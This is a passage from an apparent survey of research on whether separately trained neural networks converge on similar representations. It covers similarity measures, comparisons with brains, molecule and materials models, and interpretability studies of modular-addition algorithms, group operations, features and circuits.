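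The training objective affected this consistency most. The networks fell into three groups: classifiers trained on labels, self-supervised networks trained on images alone, and image-text networks such as CLIP. Similarities among self-supervised networks carried over best from one collection to another, and similarities between classifiers and image-text networks carried over worst. Size had a smaller effect, and it hardly mattered whether a network was a transformer or a convolutional network, the older design in which each unit processes a small patch of the image.

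Image-text networks had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture, but they were not the most consistent. The researchers suspect that training on labels or captions fits a network's representation too closely to particular categories for it to carry over to images without them. Another possible explanation they give is that they took the self-supervised networks' representations from a layer that may be further from the network's task than the layers they used for the other two groups.

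These networks were already trained, so the effect of the objective can't be cleanly separated from that of the data. Only image-text networks had learned from the very largest collections, and every network trained on ImageNet-21K was a classifier. Among networks trained on large, varied collections, the size of the training data seemed to matter little once the objective was taken into account. But consistency changed noticeably when Ciernik and colleagues added networks trained on less diverse data.

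Ciernik and colleagues' results also limit the claim that strong models all have similar representations. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, networks with similar representations had similar accuracy, and no pairs of networks were accurate but dissimilar. On ImageNet, many pairs were. One reason could be that everyday photographs contain several cues to the right answer, such as the shape of a boat or the water around it, while telling two flowers apart depends on a few details. They conclude that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

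Testing networks on a narrow subject can also reveal disagreement. *Dogs aren’t Cars* describes a test of image networks on dog breeds alone. Separating dogs from vehicles no longer counted towards the networks' similarity, and differences between architectures that the broad categories had hidden became visible. The networks that agreed most under CKA were the ones with the lowest capacity, probably because they could not represent anything beyond the obvious categories.

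### Comparing networks that have learned nothing

Comparing two untrained networks, which have their full architecture but random weights, measures the similarity that the architecture and inputs produce without any learning. Shuffling the pairing of inputs doesn't measure this similarity, because it removes it too.

Usama and Chang studied language models with up to 72 billion parameters. For 14 of these models, they found that the untrained versions were more alike than the trained ones. Average CKA fell from 0.864 to 0.612 with training, and the share of common neighbours fell from 0.592 to 0.435. They take this to mean that transformers start out similar because of their design, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own way of computing.

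The baseline shows that a CKA of 0.6 or 0.8 between two language models is not by itself evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture. A random network still mixes together the words it receives, so it will tend to place "The bank raised its rates" close to "The river bank flooded" because they share "bank". Two random networks will do this in much the same way and score high. Two trained networks may also score high because both place the sentence about rates near "Borrowing became more expensive". The scores would be similar, but the random networks' score would reflect the words in the sentences, while the trained networks' score would reflect their meaning.

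Telling these cases apart requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight similarity measures on image networks and found that linear CKA and the Procrustes distance were especially good at separating trained models from untrained ones. Training therefore changes what a representation contains, even if it doesn't raise the agreement score.

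In another analysis by Usama and Chang, the models had a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones, both above the untrained average. These figures are hard to reconcile with the trained average of 0.612 and the agreement of 0.274 in the layers after the decision point. At the least, whether training raises or lowers agreement also seems to depend on which layers are averaged.

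Agreement between an image network and a language model is more likely to depend on training than agreement between two language models. Two untrained language models receive the same words, so their representations share similarities that come from the input. An untrained image network receives pixels, and two pictures with similar pixels don't usually have captions with similar words.

### Agreement on the problems that models fail

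Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems most models failed than on problems most models solved, the opposite of what we would expect if networks converge because they represent the world correctly. They sorted their 800 problems by how many of the 14 core models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), and a test with two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters gave nearly the same gap in CKA. Pairs of models also had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

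One proposed explanation for why models' representations are more alike on hard problems is attention. In six models, attention was spread more evenly over the words of the question when the problem was hard. A model that attends to every word equally is close to averaging its input, and different models' averages of the same words look alike. On easy problems, each model concentrates on particular words in its own way. The evidence for this is correlational (between −0.41 and −0.48 in each model), and nobody has tested whether changing the attention changes the similarity.

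The pattern was clear for science questions and questions about common misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for school mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, broadly in line with the contravariance principle. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs separate testing.

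The results for single subjects are also less reliable than the overall result. Each subject had only 200 problems, and sorting them by difficulty leaves small groups of unequal size. For layers with an effective dimension of 30, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.23 with 100 problems and 0.43 with 40, so differences of 0.1 between such groups could come from their sizes. The overall comparison is safer because its two groups were larger and similar in size, with 201 and 224 problems.

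### Molecules, materials and galaxies

Models of matter are a useful test because their inputs differ from model to model more than photographs from different cameras do. Some read a molecule as a SMILES string, which lists its atoms and bonds as text (ethanol is "CCO"). Others take the positions of the atoms in space. Many of these are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations.

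*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, using up to 50,000 structures from each of several collections. The main score was CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs. On small molecules, models that read molecules as text strings agreed with models of atomic positions more than the best pairs of image and language models had agreed in the original Platonic experiments. General language models given the same strings scored about as well as the specialised string models. For proteins, models of amino-acid sequence and of folded structure agreed almost twice as strongly as the best cross-modal pairs for small molecules.

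In these cases, the two kinds of input carry nearly the same information. The small molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds largely determines the positions of the atoms. A protein's sequence similarly constrains how it folds. The results fit the weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which the information shared by the inputs limits how closely the representations can agree.

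The researchers also report that the better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium. But most of the models that did well on these materials, including UMA Medium, had trained on the same dataset, OMat24, so shared data could explain both their accuracy and their similarity to UMA Medium. The trend also appeared within families of models, which is harder to explain by shared data, though the larger models in a family also tend to be the better ones.

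Developers had trained two architectures, eSEN and EquiformerV2, on each of two collections, so these models allow a cleaner comparison of the effects of training data and architecture. On materials like those in OMat24, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 agreed more with an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than with an eSEN model trained on the other collection, so training data mattered more than architecture. On larger molecules from OMol25, which were unlike anything most of the models had been trained on, architecture mattered more.

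| Test inputs | Models group mainly by | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Materials like the training data | Training data | Differ from one another |
| Molecules unlike the training data | Architecture | Contain nearly the same, incomplete information |

To measure what the models had in common, Edamadaka and colleagues used the information imbalance. In its usual form, one takes each input's nearest neighbour in model A, looks up how close that neighbour ranks in model B, and averages over the n inputs:

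$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{n}\times\text{average rank in } B \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } A.$$

With 1,000 structures, the score is 0.002 if every structure has the same nearest neighbour in both models and about 1 if the models are unrelated. The score can also depend on which model the neighbours are taken from. If A records the composition and shape of a molecule and B records only the composition, neighbours in A will be close in B, but neighbours in B may differ in shape and so be far apart in A.

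On the familiar materials, many pairs of models scored high in both directions, so they represented different information. On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all pairs scored low in both directions, which indicates agreement, but the models predicted energies badly. The researchers describe this as a collapse onto representations that lack information needed for large, complex molecules. The agreement was also coarse, since measures of the overall arrangement rose on the unfamiliar inputs while the score for close neighbours fell.

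High agreement can therefore occur because the networks have learned little, as with the hard reasoning problems and the low-capacity image networks. The grouping by architecture and the untrained baseline both suggest that when training has taught a model little about an input, its architecture largely determines how it processes that input.

A model can also be accurate without converging with the others. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it sits in a local optimum, a solution that works for these molecules but transfers badly, and note that the Orb V3 models beat it on a broader chemical benchmark. But MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules, and most of the other models on materials. When most models in a comparison share a type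 of training data, a model whose representations differ is not necessarily wrong.

Changing how a model is trained can also make its representations more similar to those of other models. Architectures such as MACE build in the rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount, while the Orb V3 models do not. The versions of Orb V3 that compute forces from the energy and are penalized during training for breaking the rule agreed strongly with the models that have it built in, while versions with neither feature agreed weakly. A physical constraint thus seems to produce similar representations whether it is part of the architecture or the training.

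Li and Walsh (2026), at Imperial College London, used a set of reference atomic surroundings, called anchors, to map seven interatomic potentials into one space, as Kakar describes in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*. In such a method, each atom's position depends on how it relates to the anchors inside its own model, so the models' arbitrary axes don't affect the comparison. In the shared space, the models arranged the chemical elements in similar ways and reproduced the trends of the periodic table.

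The same chemical order appears in the shared space for all seven models, which is evidence of convergence. The shared space itself is not evidence, because using the same anchors for every model guarantees common axes. The chemical order is a strong regularity in any data about atoms, much like the calendar in text, so finding it in every model shows less about the finer details on which the models might differ.

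In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues used images and spectra of the same galaxies from four sky surveys. A spectrum records how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The team compared general-purpose image networks and networks built for astronomy by how many nearest neighbours their representations shared. Agreement generally rose with network size. The team tracked size, so the result is weaker evidence on whether better models of galaxies are more alike.

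### Comparing networks with brains

Of the systems compared with artificial networks, brains have the most different origins. No engineer chose their architecture, and they don't learn by the procedure used to train networks. But people choose the photographs that image networks learn from, so the training data are not independent of the human visual system.

Most comparisons use a linear map from network to brain. Researchers show the same images to both, record the network's activations X and the brain's responses Y, and look for the weights W that minimise

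$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on images that the fit did not use.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, point out that earlier surveys, including one by Conwell and colleagues, tested finished networks that differed in objective, architecture and data all at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. They instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised image network, from scratch, varying size, length of training and type of image one at a time. They compared these networks with brain recordings from eight people who looked at photographs of scenes in a high-resolution scanner, and from four people recorded with magnetoencephalography,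 which tracks the timing of brain activity.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Training, from none to complete | Largest network (7 billion weights) | 0.03 → 0.09 |
| Size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights | Training images and length | 0.096 → 0.107 |
| Images: photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | Design, length of training, 10 million images | Highest for photographs |

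The largest network's final score of 0.09 is below the smallest network's 0.096, so the figures in the first two rows probably come from different averages and are safe to compare only within a row. The averages also hide a lot of variation. The correlation was 0.45 in the small patch of brain tissue that the largest network predicted best.

Training had a much larger effect than size. The untrained score of 0.03 is again a baseline, since even random filters pass on some information about where a picture is bright or dark. A fifty-fold increase in size raised the score by only about a tenth, mostly in higher-level regions of the brain. Some of that gain may come only from the larger number of activations, the concern Schaeffer and colleagues raised about predicting mouse neurons.

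The image experiment supports part of the data view. Networks that saw only images of cells or only images of land from above still became more similar to the brain with training, especially to early visual areas. Those areas respond to edges and textures, which all three kinds of image contain. The network trained on ordinary photographs gave the best match in most of the brain regions examined. However, the people in the scanner also looked at ordinary photographs, so the test images were unfamiliar to the other two networks. This may partly explain their lower scores, as with the materials models and large molecules.

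During training, early visual areas reached half of their final score soonest, and regions further forward in the brain took much longer. The order of the layers also came to match the order of processing in the brain, with early layers predicting early responses. Before training, the order was the opposite, so it did not come from the network's design. All eight networks used the same self-supervised recipe, so the experiment doesn't show whether another objective would have led to the same result.

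The evidence from language is more mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, and concludes that they broadly support the Platonic hypothesis. Several of these studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues, whose study is in the review, counted only each model's improvement over an untrained copy of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

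Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If the match depended on models converging with scale, it should have kept rising. Studies disagree on whether training on more varied tasks improves the match. One group reported that training models to follow many kinds of instruction improved it by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

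### Causes that researchers have isolated

The evidence is strongest for the training data and the task, because researchers have varied each while holding the other fixed. The comparisons for the remaining causes leave some other factor uncontrolled.

| Possible cause | Best evidence | What still varies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | Overlap between training sets raises similarity, though weakly for text generation | Examples may come from one source even without overlap |
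| Task | New labels on the same pictures lower similarity | The labels of one artificial collection are much simpler than real tasks |
| Type of data | Photographs make DINOv3 more brain-like than cells or satellite images do | How familiar the test images are |
| Objective | It best predicts which similarities carry over between test sets | Size and source of the training data |
| Architecture | It matters less than data on familiar materials and more on unfamiliar molecules | Results cover few designs |
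| Size | Small gains in the match with brains | Number of activations available to the regression |

For language models, the effect of architecture is harder to judge than the effect of data or objective, because nearly all large models are transformers. But researchers have compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that processes text without attention.

Capability, the central cause in the Platonic hypothesis, isn't in the table because nobody can change it directly. A network becomes more capable through more data, more weights, longer training or a better objective, and each of these could change its representations independently of capability. A fair test would compare equally capable networks that were improved in different ways, such as one with more weights and one with more data from an unrelated source. If capability drives convergence, their representations should agree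 about as well as those of two networks built and trained the same way.

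## Whether separately trained networks contain the same features and circuits

Similarity scores can show that two networks arrange their inputs alike, but not that they compute in the same way. To check whether they do, researchers have to work out each network's computation. This is easiest for small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks, because researchers can run them on every possible input and compare their internal workings with known mathematics. Even so, researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on the same task use the same method.

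### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock (10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12). In the usual experiment, a network receives two whole numbers below some limit p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. It learns an embedding for each number from examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed small transformers that had learned modular addition and found that the networks turn addition into rotation about a circle. Later papers call this three-step method the clock algorithm.

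1. Place each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w is 360°·k/p for some whole number k. Its coordinates are cos(wn) and sin(wn).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b to get the point for their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

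With p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). Step 2 gives 0.5·0 + 0.87·1 = 0.87 and −0.87·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1, at 30°. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, directly opposite on the clock, scores −1.

When p is large, a little noise could make a network that uses only one circle give the wrong answer. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Trained networks therefore use several circles with different values of k, known as frequencies. With k = 17, the neighbouring numbers score −0.24, but the number seven places away scores 0.994, because 7 × 17 is one more than two full turns of 59. On circles with k = 3 and k = 44, that number scores −0.62 and 0.19. Its total score over the three circles is 0.56, compared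 with 3 for the right answer.

These three frequencies come from a network that Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The network had the circles but did not use them like a clock.

### The pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies activations by weights that it computes from the input. In the network with the three circles, Zhong and colleagues had fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so attention could only add the two embeddings together. The network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two points:

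$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On the twelve-hour clock, the pairs (0, 1), (10, 3) and (4, 9) all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie at angles of 15°, 15° and 195°, so they are all on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. To read off the sum, the network only has to find the slice, which it does by doubling the angle. Both 15° and 195° double to 30°, the position of 1. Doubling needs no multiplication, since

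$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

and two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can together compute an absolute value. The approximation is rough (at 15° the left side is 0.71 and the right side 0.87), but it peaks in the right places. The score for a candidate c comes out as

$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock's score with an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is a weakness because all pairs of opposite numbers have the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10. Extra circles make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three. A network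 with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

The extra factor also helps identify the algorithm from a network's output scores. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In the ordinary network, the difference between a and b mattered little.

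Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers, setting the attention in each somewhere between constant and ordinary. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. So changing one design setting, with the data fixed, seemed to change the algorithm.

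Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither the clock nor the pizza method. Both methods arrange the numbers in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly did this, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left analyzing these for future work.

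### Rearranging objects

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which, among other properties, doing one operation and then another is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. A network can learn to predict the result of combining two operations, just as it can learn to predict a sum.

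Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The network turns each element g of the group into a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, which is a different use of the word from the one in the rest of this subject.) It then scores every candidate c by

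$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If c is right, the matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest such sum. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

A group has several basic sets of matrices, and a network can use any combination that can tell the group's elements apart. The group of rearrangements of five objects has six such sets, excluding a trivial one. Over 50 random seeds, most networks learned two. The most common were a one-dimensional set, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a particular four-dimensional set. Some seeds produced other combinations, or more than two sets, and none produced the six-dimensional set. Transformers learned fewer sets than simpler networks,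 despite having more weights. Chughtai and colleagues could list in advance the sets a network might learn but could not predict which ones a given seed would produce, which they call weak universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found a different algorithm. They saw no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. They interpret each neuron as testing a simple fact about the combined rearrangement.

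Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements together move object 1 to place 5, which happens exactly when the first moves object 1 to some place m and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 5. The neuron gives the first rearrangement a value that depends on m, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. It gives the second the negative of the value for the place whose contents that rearrangement moves to place 5. The neuron adds the two values, which cancel if the places match and otherwise leave a remainder. It responds only to positive remainders, so it needs a partner with the signs reversed to detect the negative ones. There are 25 such facts to test, one for each of five objects in each of five places, and together they identify any of the 120 rearrangements. Mathematicians call the sets of rearrangements that get the same value cosets.

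Stander and colleagues found evidence for this reading in 128 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects and 100 trained on rearrangements of six. Over 99% of the neurons gave more uniform values within cosets than across the whole group. The researchers also predicted that the networks would do better if every neuron responded to negative remainders as well as positive ones. When they made that change, accuracy stayed perfect and the average error fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

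### What it takes to explain half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both readings were correct about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had found shuffle a small set of vectors, five of them in the most common case. A neuron that reads off one of these vectors automatically has a constant value on each coset. The full algorithm has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

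Wu and colleagues tested the explanation on the principle that researchers who understand a network should be able to prove it is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, checks it, and then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. Across 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the program proved that 45 were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation alone gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

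The new program guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks either. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from the algorithm, such as missing pairs of vectors. All 100 networks solved the task almost perfectly and had both properties that earlier researchers had noticed. So networks with the same design, data and accuracy can share these properties and still differ in how their neurons fit together. But a failed guarantee is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the program may have been too pessimistic.

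The work also explains part of the variation between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest circuit for the more common set needs 25 neurons, and the smallest for the other needs 100. Ranking all the sets by the size of their vector sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. Which sets a network learns is random, but it is more likely to learn those that need smaller circuits.

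Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. Such interventions can rule out an explanation, but passing them is only modest support for it.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that researchers had been comparing networks at too fine a level. They looked at every neuron in the first layer of clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. Before the step that removes negative values, almost all the neurons had the same form, a wave in a plus a wave in b:

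$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi).$$

Such a neuron responds most to numbers that are close together on its circle. With p = 59 and k = 17, the numbers closest to 0 on that circle are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call a group like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in the group for every frequency.

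This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks use an approximate version, in which the groups have soft edges and work even when p is prime and has no smaller factors other than 1.

The researchers also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m of them at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a share δ of its own score, provided that

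$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For a 50% chance of a 10% margin, this gives 4 frequencies for p = 59, 6 for p = 590 and 8 for p = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of p, in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned every possible frequency (29 for p = 59). Adding either a layer or trainable embeddings cut the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

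They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write breadth-first search with different data structures and get very different machine code, but the algorithm is the same. But their definition of the shared algorithm is extremely broad. Their proof shows that any neuron with a wave-shaped response activates on an approximate coset, so once the neurons are waves, the abstract algorithm follows almost automatically. The main evidence for universality is that so many networks learn waves and use few frequencies. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed additional kinds of wave to fit the data.

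In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. For each frequency, they examined the shape that the combined activations of all the neurons using it trace out over all inputs. They proved that if the two waves in each neuron are aligned (φ = ψ), the shape is the flat disc on which the pizza works. If the waves are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates of a and b turns the torus into the disc. In hundreds of trained networks, the first layers of both clock and pizza networks gave the disc, including in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. A design that feeds a and b into the network side by side gave the torus.

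Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores and how they respond to changes in the embeddings, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on the first layer's activations before the nonlinear step. So clock and pizza networks could share a first layer and still differ in how they finish the calculation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the shapes in networks of up to three layers and found them nearly identical there too, with slightly fewer discs in the later layers of the clock networks. Small differences in where neurons respond most strongly were statistically significant.

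How much these networks have in common therefore depends on the level at which one describes them.

| Level of description | Whether networks match |
|---|---|
| Frequencies or sets of matrices | They vary with the seed, with a bias towards cheap ones |
| Steps of the calculation | Zhong and colleagues found two or more methods, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found variants of one |
| General strategy | The same in almost all the networks that McCracken and colleagues examined |

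*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that the waves emerge from random starting weights through a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which parts of the network that happen to start in a favourable state come to dominate during training. This would explain why every network learns waves and why the seed determines which ones.

### Neurons and features in language models

Researchers who study language models mostly compare parts of them, because nobody knows the full set of correct algorithms for predicting text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared the simplest parts, individual neurons, across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. When the models were given the same text, only a few per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same words in every model. Those neurons usually had a recognisable function, so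 the neurons that people can interpret seem to be the most likely to recur.

This small share agrees with the earlier results on image classifiers, where most neurons in the deeper layers had no close partner in another copy. But because of superposition, two models could contain the same features with almost no matching neurons, so researchers also compare the features that sparse autoencoders learn from each model.

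One can compare two models this way by training an autoencoder on each, running the same text through both, and pairing each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlate with it best. Lan and colleagues (2024) did this for pairs of language models and compared the directions of the paired features. The geometric relations among the features were more similar across models than they were when features were paired at random. *Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a transformer and to Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Most of the features found in one model had a similar counterpart in the other. This second comparison is the better test of universality, because the two designs move information between words in different ways.

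However, the dictionaries also depend on how they were trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the autoencoders' random seeds, and got substantially different sets of features. One reason this can happen is that a dictionary has a limited number of entries, and there are many good ways to choose them. One autoencoder might use a single entry for birds, while another uses one for seabirds and one for songbirds.

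Because dictionaries trained on the same model differ, comparing dictionaries can make two models look less similar or more similar than they are. Suppose that two dictionaries for the same model share 40% of their features, and that dictionaries for two different models share 30%. The 30% is three quarters of the overlap that a perfect match between the models would give, so the agreement is stronger than it looks. Conversely, a feature that appears in both models could be one that almost any dictionary would include. A fair comparison therefore needs several dictionaries per model, to measure the overlap that a perfect match would give.

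Researchers who match features between trained networks would also have to run the same procedure on random networks, to subtract the similarity that exists without training. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models on standard automated scores. Even random activations depend on the words of the text, which explains the high CKA between untrained language models. It probably explains this result too, because an autoencoder can then find a feature for a particular word or a common phrase.

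### Circuits across language and vision models

Circuits are harder to find than features, but they provide stronger evidence, because researchers test them by intervening in the model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their four tasks was to identify who receives something. For example, if a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave away a drink, the model should name Mary. They searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations everywhere else with those from a sentence whose correct answer was "John".

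The same types of attention head appeared in the circuits of models of different sizes, after similar amounts of training text. For example, heads that copy the correct name to the output emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Larger models used larger circuits. As with modular addition, the overall strategy was more stable than the components, since individual heads often changed function later in training, and sometimes lost their useful behaviour, while the model kept solving the task in the same overall way.

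In the original study of the John and Mary task, which used another model, heads that suppress repeated words made the model's answer worse by lowering the score of the correct name. In Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong one. The same type of component can therefore have opposite effects on the same task in two models. The agreement across Pythia models of different sizes is also less surprising than agreement between unrelated models would be, because the Pythia models all learned from the same text in the same order.

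*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, compare numbers. Within the Qwen family, models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the information about the comparison. In the other families, this information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components. All these models could do the task, so the same behaviour came from different mechanisms. Models in one family usually share much of their training data and design, which could explain their similar circuits. The comparison can't separate the effects of data and design, because the families differ in both.

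Evidence from image classifiers is more favourable to universality. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained one dictionary of features jointly on several layers of two large vision models. They then looked for the features that both models used to recognise a given class, such as rabbits. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89 to 98% of the accuracy of each model's full circuit. Hundreds of other features were present in both models, but only one model's circuit used them.

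Using one dictionary for both models makes matching easier, because separate dictionaries can divide up the same concept differently. Another random seed could still produce a different shared dictionary. The percentages are also relative to the accuracy of the circuits the method found, which may be lower than the original models' accuracy. The most convincing result is an intervention in which Thasarathan and colleagues transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model. This would be hard to do if the shared features were only correlated with the ones the models use.

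The vision and number results are not directly comparable, because the vision study trained its dictionary to find what two models share, while the number study looked for the components that matter most in each model separately. If two models use different layers or heads for the same feature, the vision study's method would still find the shared feature, but a comparison of particular heads would show a difference.

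### The same picture from different networks

All of these studies compare networks trained in broadly the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks that came from different kinds of search. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all the coordinates produces a single picture. Researchers can check this output completely. They can also display each hidden neuron as a picture by colouring every pixel according to how strongly the neuron responds there.

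Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures drawn by neural networks. The site made random changes to a network, visitors chose the results they liked, and the process repeated with the chosen networks. Researchers later used ordinary gradient-based training to make other networks reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network drew almost identical images, but their hidden neurons had very different activation patterns. In the bred networks, neurons tended to correspond to sensible parts of the image, and changing one weight could alter a meaningful property, such as how far a skull's mouth is open. In the trained networks, the patterns were disorderly patches, and similar changes to the weights mostly distorted the image.

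The researchers call the second kind of internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one property disturbs others. The researchers suspect that large models have the same fault, which would make them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

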